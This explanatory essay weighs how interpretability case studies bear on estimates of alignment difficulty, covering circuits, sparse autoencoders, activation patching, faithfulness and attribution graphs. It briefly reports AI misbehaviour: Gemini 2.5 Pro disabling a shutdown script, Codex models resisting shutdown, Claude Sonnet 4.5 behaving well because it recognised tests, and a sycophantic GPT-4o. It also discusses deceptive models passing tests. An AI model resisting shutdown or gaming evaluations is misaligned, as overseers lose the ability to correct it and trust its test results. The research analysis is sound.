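# How much interpretability case studies show about the difficulty of AI alignment

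## What interpretability case studies and estimates of alignment difficulty are

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, but training sets the network's internal numbers, and nobody writes down the resulting mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. A case study is a detailed account of the internal mechanism behind one or a few behaviours in one model.

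AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. Alignment difficulty is how much work, and what kind, this would take for advanced systems, and researchers disagree about it widely. Interpretability case studies are relevant because good behaviour may not settle the dispute, as a system trying to deceive its testers would also behave well in tests. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes this point in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that as long as nobody can look inside a model and catch it planning to deceive, the debate rests on theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others laughable.

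### Layers, attention heads and activations

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should predict "Mary". GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, gets this right almost every time. It has become a standard subject of interpretability research because it is small and public.

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through twelve layers, and each layer adds something to the vector at each position in the text. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is any intermediate value the network computes, such as the vector at the word "Mary" after the fifth layer.

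Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small and 144 in all. A head moves information between positions. For example, it can read information from the residual stream at "Mary" and write it into the residual stream at the final "to". A head can read from earlier positions but not later ones. The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each position separately, and its units are the network's neurons. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at "to" into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

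Researchers measure how well the model handles the example by subtracting the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary". A positive logit difference means that the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated 100,000 sentences of this kind and found that the logit difference averaged 3.56 and was positive in 99.3% of them.

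### Features and circuits

Studying a network one neuron at a time is difficult because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many concepts. This also makes the connections between neurons hard to interpret. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) points out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations.

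Olah and colleagues therefore took the feature as their basic unit. A feature is a direction in a model's activations, or weighted combination of neurons, that researchers take to represent one concept. In the example sentence, a feature might activate strongly wherever a name appears for the second time.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find such features. Its encoder converts an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on. Its decoder then approximates x by adding up one direction dᵢ per feature, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises differences between x and x̂, and the second pushes most feature strengths to zero, so that only a few features account for any one token. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*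 (2023) split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features this way. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt vectors explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

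A circuit is a small part of a model's network of components that its discoverers say carries out a given behaviour. The components differ between studies. In image models, Olah and colleagues connected features, such as a car detector that draws on detectors for wheels and windows. Wang and colleagues connected whole attention heads, and their circuit for sentences like the one about John and Mary has 26 of them. More recent work on language models again uses features. In Amodei's example, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin".

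Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trace circuits of this last kind in *Circuit Tracing* by replacing a model's MLPs with a more readable substitute, built from features by a relative of the sparse autoencoder. In an 18-layer test model, their best substitute predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. The substitute may reach an answer by a different route than the original, so they check the circuit they drew by altering the features in the original model and seeing whether the effects match.

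### How researchers test a component

A head that reads from "Mary" might have nothing to do with the answer. To find out, a researcher has to interfere with it.

Ablation is a blunter method, in which the researcher replaces a component's activation and checks whether the behaviour breaks. The simplest replacement is zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the activation's usual level. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, so they switched to average activations over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This preserved information about sentence structure and removed information about which name played which role.

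Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure, which can be applied to the running example. The researcher picks a second sentence that differs in one respect, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John". She runs the model on this sentence and saves its activations. Then she runs the original sentence but overwrites one activation, such as the output of one head at the final "to", with the saved value. If the prediction shifts from "Mary" towards "John", that head carries information about who is giving and who is receiving. Repeating this for every head shows where the information travels. The same method works for facts. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by copying an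 activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum, after which the model places the Colosseum in Paris.

The second sentence determines what the experiment can detect. Both sentences above are in English and call for a name, so patching between them cannot find the components that process English or detect that a name is needed. If the researcher instead changes the second "John" to "Alice", so that no name occurs twice, she finds the components that respond to repetition.

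The direction of patching also matters. Suppose an intact prompt produces the behaviour and a corrupted version does not. Copying an activation from the intact run into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from corrupted to intact tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a small logical example that the two tests can give different results. If an output needs both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, restoring A works, but corrupting A has no effect. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss parts of the mechanism.

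### How faithfulness is computed

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they ask how much of the behaviour it accounts for. They ablate everything outside the circuit, run what remains, and compare the result with the full model. Faithfulness is the measure of that match. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it as a simple ratio. On 200 sentences of the John-and-Mary type, the full GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.484 and the circuit alone had 3.119:

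faithfulness = 3.119 / 3.484 = 0.895

The ideal score is 1. A score well above 1 is also a failure, because the circuit is then doing something that the model does not do. Because logits are on a logarithmic scale, a score of 0.895 slightly overstates how closely the circuit matches the model. The model's logit difference of 3.484 corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the circuit's 3.119 corresponds to about 23 to 1.

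Other papers compute the score differently, so faithfulness figures from two papers are not always comparable. Wang and colleagues report the gap between model and circuit, 0.46 out of 3.56, which amounts to 87% of the model's performance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) first subtracts the score of a fully ablated model, m(∅), from both the circuit's score m(C) and the full model's score m(G):

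faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here 0 means that the circuit does no better than a model with everything ablated. When the full model barely beats the ablated one, the denominator is small, so the score can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1. Of the 817 values in that paper's tables for circuits on different versions of a task, 125 were outside that range, the lowest at −0.85 and the highest at 2.49.

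An explanation can score perfectly on faithfulness and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical parallel circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Each circuit would pass the faithfulness test alone, but an account of only one would leave out half the mechanism.

### Estimates of alignment difficulty

Nobody can measure alignment difficulty directly, because the systems that people worry about most do not exist yet. Researchers instead assign probabilities to different scenarios. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) distinguishes three kinds. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient. One such technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a plausible outcome, but a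 large and focused scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, alignment is essentially unsolvable, and the right response is not to build very advanced systems.

The document describes two uses for interpretability. In "medium-hard" scenarios, success at mechanistic interpretability seems to be the most promising way to make systems safe. The second use is finding out which scenario is the real one. A model that passes even very hard behavioural tests might be well aligned or might only be pretending to be, and Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to tell these cases apart by other means, but "merely very difficult with interpretability".

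Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) turns the spectrum into a scale. It builds on an informal version by Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic. Each level corresponds to the technique that would be sufficient to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. A 2024 follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, groups the levels into easy, medium and hard.

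| Level | Band | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy | Ordinary training; models follow the common-sense meaning of instructions |
| 2 | Easy | Careful RLHF |
| 3 | Easy | Constitutional AI, which adds feedback from AI models to human feedback |
| 4 | Medium | Scalable oversight: AI tools help people supervise work they could not check alone |
| 5 | Medium | Scalable oversight, improved by AI research assistants |
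| 6 | Medium | Oversight with advanced interpretability tools that detect deceptive processing |
| 7 | Medium | Contained experiments on potentially catastrophic systems |
| 8 | Hard | A theory, worked out in advance, of how models generalise |
| 9 | Hard | A new kind of AI in place of deep learning |
| 10 | Hard | Nothing; alignment is impossible |

The numbers rank the levels of difficulty but don't measure the gaps between them. Martin suspects big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. He assumes that from level 4 up, a capable system with perfect ratings from human evaluators has probably learned to please them rather than to do what they intended. From level 7 up, he assumes that systems can alter their own internal processing to escape interpretability tools. Interpretability results are therefore most relevant to the middle of the scale, and someone who is confident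 that the difficulty is 2 or 9 has less reason to care about them.

An estimate of alignment difficulty assigns probabilities to the levels of such a scale. A person might put 30% on the easy band, 50% on the medium and 20% on the hard (invented figures, but typical in form). In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, uses Olah's comparisons, in which alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, the Apollo programme, or settling P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. He doubts that it is quite as hard as P versus NP, but sees little evidence against the Apollo level and keeps substantial probability on the hard worlds. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, argues for caution about the good news so far because current models are not really superhuman,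 so researchers are still working "on easy mode".

People disagree about how difficult alignment is partly because they have different goals in mind. Martin notes that one person may require a technique that works at any level of intelligence, while another would accept aligning a system just capable enough to take over alignment research. They could agree on every detail of a case study and still estimate the difficulty differently.

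### From a circuit to the estimate

A case study changes an estimate by moving probability from one scenario to another. How much it should move depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is under one scenario than under another. But a circuit for completing a sentence about John and Mary is a long way from any scenario about advanced AI, and the inference has to pass through five links:

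1. The finding is real. The components do what the researchers say they do, and the result does not come from a quirk of the method.
2. It holds beyond its prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching makes no statement about a model's behaviour outside the set of prompts in the experiment.
3. It holds in other models. Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks, and they labelled the claim speculative.
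4. It holds for behaviours that matter to safety. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.
5. It makes alignment easier or harder. Amodei concedes that even a complete list of a model's concepts and circuits would leave a gap between theory and practical use.

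Doubts about each link compound. If a reader gives each of the first four links an 80% chance of holding, assuming the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. That figure doesn't include doubt about what the finding implies for alignment.

A case study can also count as evidence about the method rather than the mechanism. Working out who received a drink is a harmless ability, but successfully explaining how a model does it might suggest that the same tools will one day explain deception. This argument relies on the same links, except that here the method has to work on new prompts, larger models and more serious behaviours. The following sections cover each link in turn.

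## Ask what the finding would show if it were true

The last of the five links between a circuit and an estimate of alignment difficulty is the quickest to check. A reader can assume that a finding is real and holds for other prompts, larger models and more serious behaviours, then ask whether it would make alignment look easier or harder, and by how much. If it would do neither, she can skip the other checks.

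### Predictions before results

It helps to decide what a finding would show before reading the results, because people can fit almost any result to a view they already hold. For example, researchers at Anthropic have found that a language model plans ahead for rhymes when it writes poetry. An optimist about alignment can point out that the researchers could see the planning, while a pessimist can point out that the model plans without saying so. If finding no planning would have left the optimist just as pleased and the pessimist just as worried, neither has learned anything about alignment from the result.

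Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest with odds, which compare the probability of one hypothesis with that of another:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is the probability of the result if alignment is easy, divided by its probability if alignment is hard.

Suppose a reader thinks alignment has a 25% chance of being easy and a 75% chance of being hard, or odds of 1 to 3 (the figures here are invented). Researchers are about to test whether the reasoning a model writes out actually produces its answers. She thinks there is an 80% chance they will find that it does if alignment is easy, and a 40% chance if alignment is hard. That finding would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 and would raise her odds to 2 to 3, or a 40% chance that alignment is easy. The opposite finding would have a ratio of 0.2 / 0.6 =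 1/3 and would lower her odds to 1 to 9, or a 10% chance.

Once she has written down both numbers, she can't treat a match as good news and then dismiss a mismatch. She may also notice that even a match leaves her thinking alignment is probably hard. The calculation assumes she would have heard about the result either way, which is often untrue of published case studies. A later section adjusts for this.

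### Tools, models and costs

A finding can bear on alignment difficulty in three ways, and it is worth making a separate prediction for each.

A finding may show that tools for checking models work. Amodei describes an experiment in which one team deliberately put a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. The experiment isn't evidence about how often models develop such flaws on their own, because this one was planted. It does bear on how much work remains, since developers who can find a flaw are better placed to fix it. But Amodei credits interpretability tools in only some of the successes, so the result supports auditing in general more than it supports interpretability.

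A finding may also show what models are like inside, such as whether they have hidden goals or reason honestly. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gives an example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. If it did so to preserve itself, that would be bad news. The team read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and concluded that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This should somewhat reassure anyone who feared self-preservation, but the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally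 resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

Another question is how much work each explanation takes. Amodei suspects that even a small model may have a billion or more concepts, far more than Anthropic's autoencoders found in Claude 3 Sonnet. He also expects millions of circuits, and researchers had found only a small number of them, by hand. If every circuit needs a new research project, nobody will ever get through them all. If later circuits reuse parts of earlier ones, so that the thousandth takes an afternoon, the task may be manageable. A single case study cannot show which is true, because the trend would only appear across a series of them.

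The same finding can be a reason both to raise and to lower an estimate of how difficult alignment is. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to the DeepMind team, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers then used a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that they could add or subtract to change its behaviour. They computed it from a pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

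This is encouraging evidence about tools, because a simple intervention partly repaired a broken test. But it is discouraging about models, since Sonnet 4.5 had behaved well partly because it thought someone was testing it. The DeepMind team mentions, but doubts, a more innocent explanation. The vector might have carried some content related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it.

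### The exchange under Nanda's walkthrough

In 2022, two informed people accepted the same finding but disagreed about its weight. Neel Nanda, who later co-wrote the guide to activation patching and led DeepMind's interpretability team, recorded a video about the John-and-Mary circuit with three of its discoverers. He published it as *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* and called the circuit "maybe the third example" of a well-understood circuit in a real model. A reader challenged him in the comments. The reply is almost certainly Nanda's, since the challenge is addressed to the post's author.

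The commenter began by arguing that we should expect this sort of work to succeed even in a world where nobody can tell whether a future AI is deceiving them. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Nanda agreed that all the data so far were "equally consistent" with mechanistic interpretability scaling up to catch a deceptive model and with it working on easy problems but failing totally on hard ones. But he still took the circuit as evidence in favour of "it working really well".

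Nanda's two statements are consistent if there is a third possibility, that interpretability fails even on easy problems. Finding the circuit makes that less likely and the other two possibilities more likely, but it doesn't favour either of those two over the other if both predict the circuit equally well. The table works this through with invented figures for two imaginary readers. Both think interpretability is twice as likely to succeed only on easy problems as to go on to succeed on harder ones, but before the finding they disagreed about how likely it was to fail even on easy ones.

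| Possibility | Chance of finding such a circuit | Reader who doubted it: before → after | Reader who expected it: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scales to detecting deception | 80% | 20% → 29% | 30% → 32% |
| Works only on easy problems | 80% | 40% → 57% | 60% → 65% |
| Fails even on easy problems | 20% | 40% → 14% | 10% → 3% |

The commenter resembles the reader in the last column. They told Nanda that most of the updating should have happened already, because neuroscientists had worked out how a toad's brain detects prey, rather than because of Olah's work on image models. The commenter knew of this research, by Jörg-Peter Ewert, through the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett's *Eliminate the Middletoad!* (1987) had suggested that the toad might be the first creature whose whole brain scientists could come to understand.

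Nanda didn't know the example and doubted that particular neuroscience results were more than weakly relevant to AI. The commenter conceded that the analogy was weak and that they didn't know the details of the toad work. They relied instead on the broader observation that scientists who study a big, mysterious network usually find something interesting.

That observation is enough for the commenter's purpose, because it makes total failure unlikely whatever one thinks of toads. Nanda also counted about two well-understood circuits in real models already, so a third should have changed his view less than the first. He could still reasonably reply that many people in 2022 thought language models were inscrutable, and that they had something to learn. But the odds between the top two rows stay at 1 to 2 for both imaginary readers, and those are the odds that matter for catching deception.

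Nanda then asked what evidence would persuade the commenter that understanding mechanisms is enough for understanding deception. The commenter started from ROME, a method for editing a fact stored in a language model by changing one MLP layer, and imagined extending it to larger parts of the network with more data. If researchers could then understand the result mechanistically, with an amount of work that was "actually sublinear" in the range of examples they wanted to understand, that would be strong evidence. Sublinear work grows more slowly than the number of examples. If it grew with the square root, for instance, 10,000 examples would take 100 times as much work as one. The commenter also described the opposite world, in which each new behaviour is an unrelated problem, or the easy ones run out.

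This answer is useful because it commits the commenter in advance, and because another circuit like the one for John and Mary would not satisfy it. The commenter guessed that detailed explanation would not scale to complicated models of the world. They expected the useful methods to reveal abstract properties of a network without anyone understanding the details, which some researchers would find unsatisfying.

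### Optimists and sceptics

Amodei is among the most optimistic about interpretability. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing problems such as deception and power-seeking. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. His case rests largely on the pace of progress, since a year earlier researchers could neither trace a model's thoughts nor identify millions of concepts inside it. He still worried that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready. The weak point in his argument is that the progress he describes is mostly in the number of features and circuits found, which could level off well short of what a reliable scan needs.

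Charbel-Raphaël Segerie is much more doubtful. His 2023 essay "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability" disputes most of the ways in which the field is supposed to reduce risk. In a later dialogue, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, he claims that using interpretability to audit a model for deception is out of reach. He argues that looking at random parts of a model is clearly insufficient. The alternative, called enumerative safety, is to list every type of feature and check for dangerous ones. Segerie considers this very poorly specified and says that similar attempts on vision models didn't quite work. If he is right, even many successful case studies might barely change the odds of detecting deception.

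Commenters on the essay argued at length. One complained that Segerie had mixed sensible points with unjustified assertions and attacks on positions that nobody held. Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, instead accused the field's defenders of a motte and bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He agreed that a better understanding of neural networks would be great, but said most leading research did not seem likely to provide it in a form useful for safety any time soon. Readers can ask which of the two claims a case study supports.

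Sceptics can also find results encouraging and remain sceptical. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue, one participant said that early results from dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, had made them more optimistic overall. They still thought the field was far from achieving its ambitious goals, because its explanations didn't account for much of what models can do.

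In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025), a researcher at Stanford, answers the sceptics but concedes their most important point. He responds to the claim that networks are too complex to understand by arguing that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to study than living things, and biologists seem undaunted by those. He also gives examples to counter the claim that interpretability never improves anything. In one, research on induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text, led to better designs for state space models, a rival to the transformer.

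But Potts says he still has no success story for safety. His example is the version of GPT-4o that flattered users to an extreme degree in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced it through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for it. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour, and would invest in interpretability for when those tests stop working. Because Potts defends the field, his choice is good evidence that its case studies had not yet become safety tools as of August 2025.

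The work on Sonnet 4.5 is closer to what Potts was looking for. But the method that worked there required very little of the understanding that case studies are meant to provide, which mattered a lot to the DeepMind team.

### DeepMind's change of strategy

In December 2025 the team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse engineer neural networks. It now starts with a goal that matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work. One such goal is to stop models from acting differently when they are being tested. The team then chooses a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal, and tries the simplest methods first. The team considers a proxy task good if success would make you believe you had made progress. This means success should have a likelihood ratio well above 1.

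The team had two broad reasons. First, models had changed and now showed behaviours, such as recognising tests, that researchers had previously only been able to theorise about. Second, the team was disappointed with ambitious interpretability, including its own work. Sparse autoencoders left an error that showed no sign of going away, and larger ones kept picking up new concepts from it. Ablation gave unclear results because of self-repair, in which other components compensate for the missing one. Newer systems made the problem harder still because they work over many steps and use outside tools.

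The team learned its most painful lesson from sparse autoencoders. For the first half of 2024, it tried to make them reconstruct activations more accurately without knowing how accurate they had to be to become useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says he didn't learn much in those months. The team then tested whether a classifier built from a few of the features would perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary classifier, as it should if the features were as meaningful as researchers hoped. It generally performed no better.

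Nanda now thinks that sparse autoencoders are "pretty great" at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. When researchers already know which concept they want, the autoencoders work less well than steering vectors and linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said he was a big convert to probes, which he called really boring but effective.

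The team also suspects that the field's record is mixed because networks contain some legible structure, which reveals the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the legible part and made little progress on the rest. If this is correct, researchers will find clear circuits in almost any model, whether or not anyone can ever understand the whole of it, so finding another one would be very weak evidence that complete understanding is possible.

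The first comment under the announcement objected to choosing research this way. The commenter argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that it is nearly impossible to know in advance how they will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted what their theories would lead to. The team had anticipated a version of this objection and thought it might be true. Its members disagree about how much undirected research to do, but they expect the field to do too much of it anyway because researchers enjoy it, so they want the next researcher to lean toward directed work. They still want ambitious reverse engineering to continue, but they think its value should be demonstrated on tasks, like that of any other approach.

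Even that condition could be too strict, because a project might discover something true about a model and still do worse than a well-written prompt on every practical task. The team partly allows for this by accepting predictions as tasks. Researchers who think they understand a mechanism can predict what an intervention will do, then try it.

The change of strategy is bad news for alignment if safety requires a complete understanding of a model, for instance to prove that it contains no deception. A well-resourced team worked for years without getting close to that, and the obstacles it lists resemble the commenter's world in which explaining a model never gets easier. The news is better if partial understanding is enough. Anthropic's researchers understood very little of what was happening inside Sonnet 4.5, but a vector from a single pair of prompts still helped them. The Sonnet result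 doesn't show whether such rough tools will keep working on much more capable systems.

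## Find out how the example was chosen

Readers of a case study see the result that worked and rarely see the attempts that came before it. A published success is typical of a method that can explain nine prompts in ten and a lucky find for one that can explain one in a hundred, but the published account might look the same in both cases.

Researchers choose which behaviour, model and prompt to study. They then choose which part of the network to show, how much to simplify the diagram, and whether to publish. Any of these choices can create a selection effect, in which published examples differ systematically from unpublished ones.

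Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is a good study to learn from because the researchers wrote openly about many of these choices. It traces about ten behaviours, from adding two-digit numbers to refusing dangerous requests, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

### How an attribution graph works

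An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model takes to produce one token of its answer to one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues explain the method in a companion paper.

The researchers first replace Haiku's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute built from features, as they did with their 18-layer test model. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so it misses a good part of what the original MLPs compute.

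On each prompt, the researchers add the missing part back. Each correction appears in the graph as an error node, which can influence later features, but nobody can interpret it or trace what caused it. The researchers also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from the others. The graph can therefore show what information a head moved from one word to another, but not why the head read from that word.

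With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, and the researchers can calculate it:

effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight is the sum over all routes from feature s to feature t that don't pass through another feature. The total input to t is the sum of all the effects that arrive at it, including those from error nodes.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so a pruning algorithm removes the nodes and connections that have little influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues show what this pruning loses on one prompt, in which the model has to complete an acronym. Completeness is roughly the share of the input to the important nodes that the graph still accounts for, with removed nodes counted as errors.

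| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers then group related features by hand into supernodes, such as a single box for several features that respond to Texas. They tried to automate this step, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku until the researchers test it by altering features in the original model.

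### Dallas and the rabbit

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The graph suggests that it does both, because it contains a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" as well as the path through "Texas" that Amodei describes.

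Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step path by suppressing parts of it. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

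The swap is good evidence for an intermediate step, because if the model had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, the researchers would have had no state to replace. They also tried other replacements, and had to inject the new features more strongly when those features did not represent a US state.

The second example is a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the newline token, before the second line had begun. They had expected Haiku to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line ending in "habit". The "rabbit" features also contributed to the earlier word "like", which suggests that the model was writing towards its planned ending.

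The researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. That figure measures how often an inserted plan controls the line, not how often the method can detect a plan the model made itself. They found features for words the model itself had planned in only about half of the poems they investigated, which is closer to a detection rate. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

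The sample lines also show how forceful the injections were. After a first line ending in "light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. One line that the researchers present as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare". The injected word can evidently override the rhyme that a natural plan is meant to produce, so the 70% is weaker evidence about ordinary planning than it seems.

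### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the examples they published as success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample". A later section covers how the study's hit rate, meaning that quarter, should affect an estimate of alignment difficulty.

The estimate is informal. Lindsey and colleagues say it is difficult to quantify precisely, and they both chose the prompts and judged whether their own explanations were satisfying. The method might do better on ordinary text, because many words are easy to predict, or worse, because the researchers chose simple prompts to limit the errors in their substitute model.

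The failures are also concentrated in certain kinds of prompt. According to the limitations section of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the method works poorly when the reasoning can't be reduced to one crucial token, when it takes many internal steps, and when the prompt is longer than about a hundred tokens. It also works poorly on obscure names and disguised language, on answers that copy an earlier word, and for explaining why a model did not do something, such as refuse a harmful request.

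Ameisen and colleagues work through several cases where their method fails. In one, a user asks for password-stealing software in scrambled capitals and misspellings, and the model refuses. Almost every node on the scrambled words is an error node, so the graph cannot show how the model recognised the request. In another, the model correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traces this answer to the letter next to 1945, but doesn't show why the model picked 1945.

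These gaps matter a lot for alignment because the method does badly on long tasks, long chains of reasoning and disguised requests, which especially interest safety researchers. Readers therefore shouldn't assume that it would explain a quarter of the cases they care about. In any case study, they should look for both a hit rate and a description of the failures, because the description may tell them more.

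### Behaviour, model and prompt

Rhyme was a sensible choice because the rhyming word has a known place at the end of the line and the model has some freedom over what comes before it. But planning may also be unusually easy to find in rhyme. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), researchers used transcoder features to look for plans in other behaviours of small transformers. Only rhyme produced the clear clusters of features they needed; code and cooking did not. The researchers think this is because poems and nursery rhymes are common enough on the web for models to develop specialised representations of rhyming sounds. They add that the models may still plan code or recipes in a form the method cannot locate.

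A reader can check whether researchers list the behaviours they tried and abandoned. If they don't, she can ask what made the published behaviour easier to study than similar ones.

The choice of model can change the result too. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), researchers gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. It replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and they found no evidence that it had planned the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen studied the Qwen-3 family in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). They could change the rhyme in the larger models (8 to 14 billion parameters) by strengthening features for a different rhyming sound. But they found little sign that the models worked backwards from a planned word, as Haiku seemed to do when it wrote "like". Reading only one of these three studies could give someone a very different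 idea of whether language models plan.

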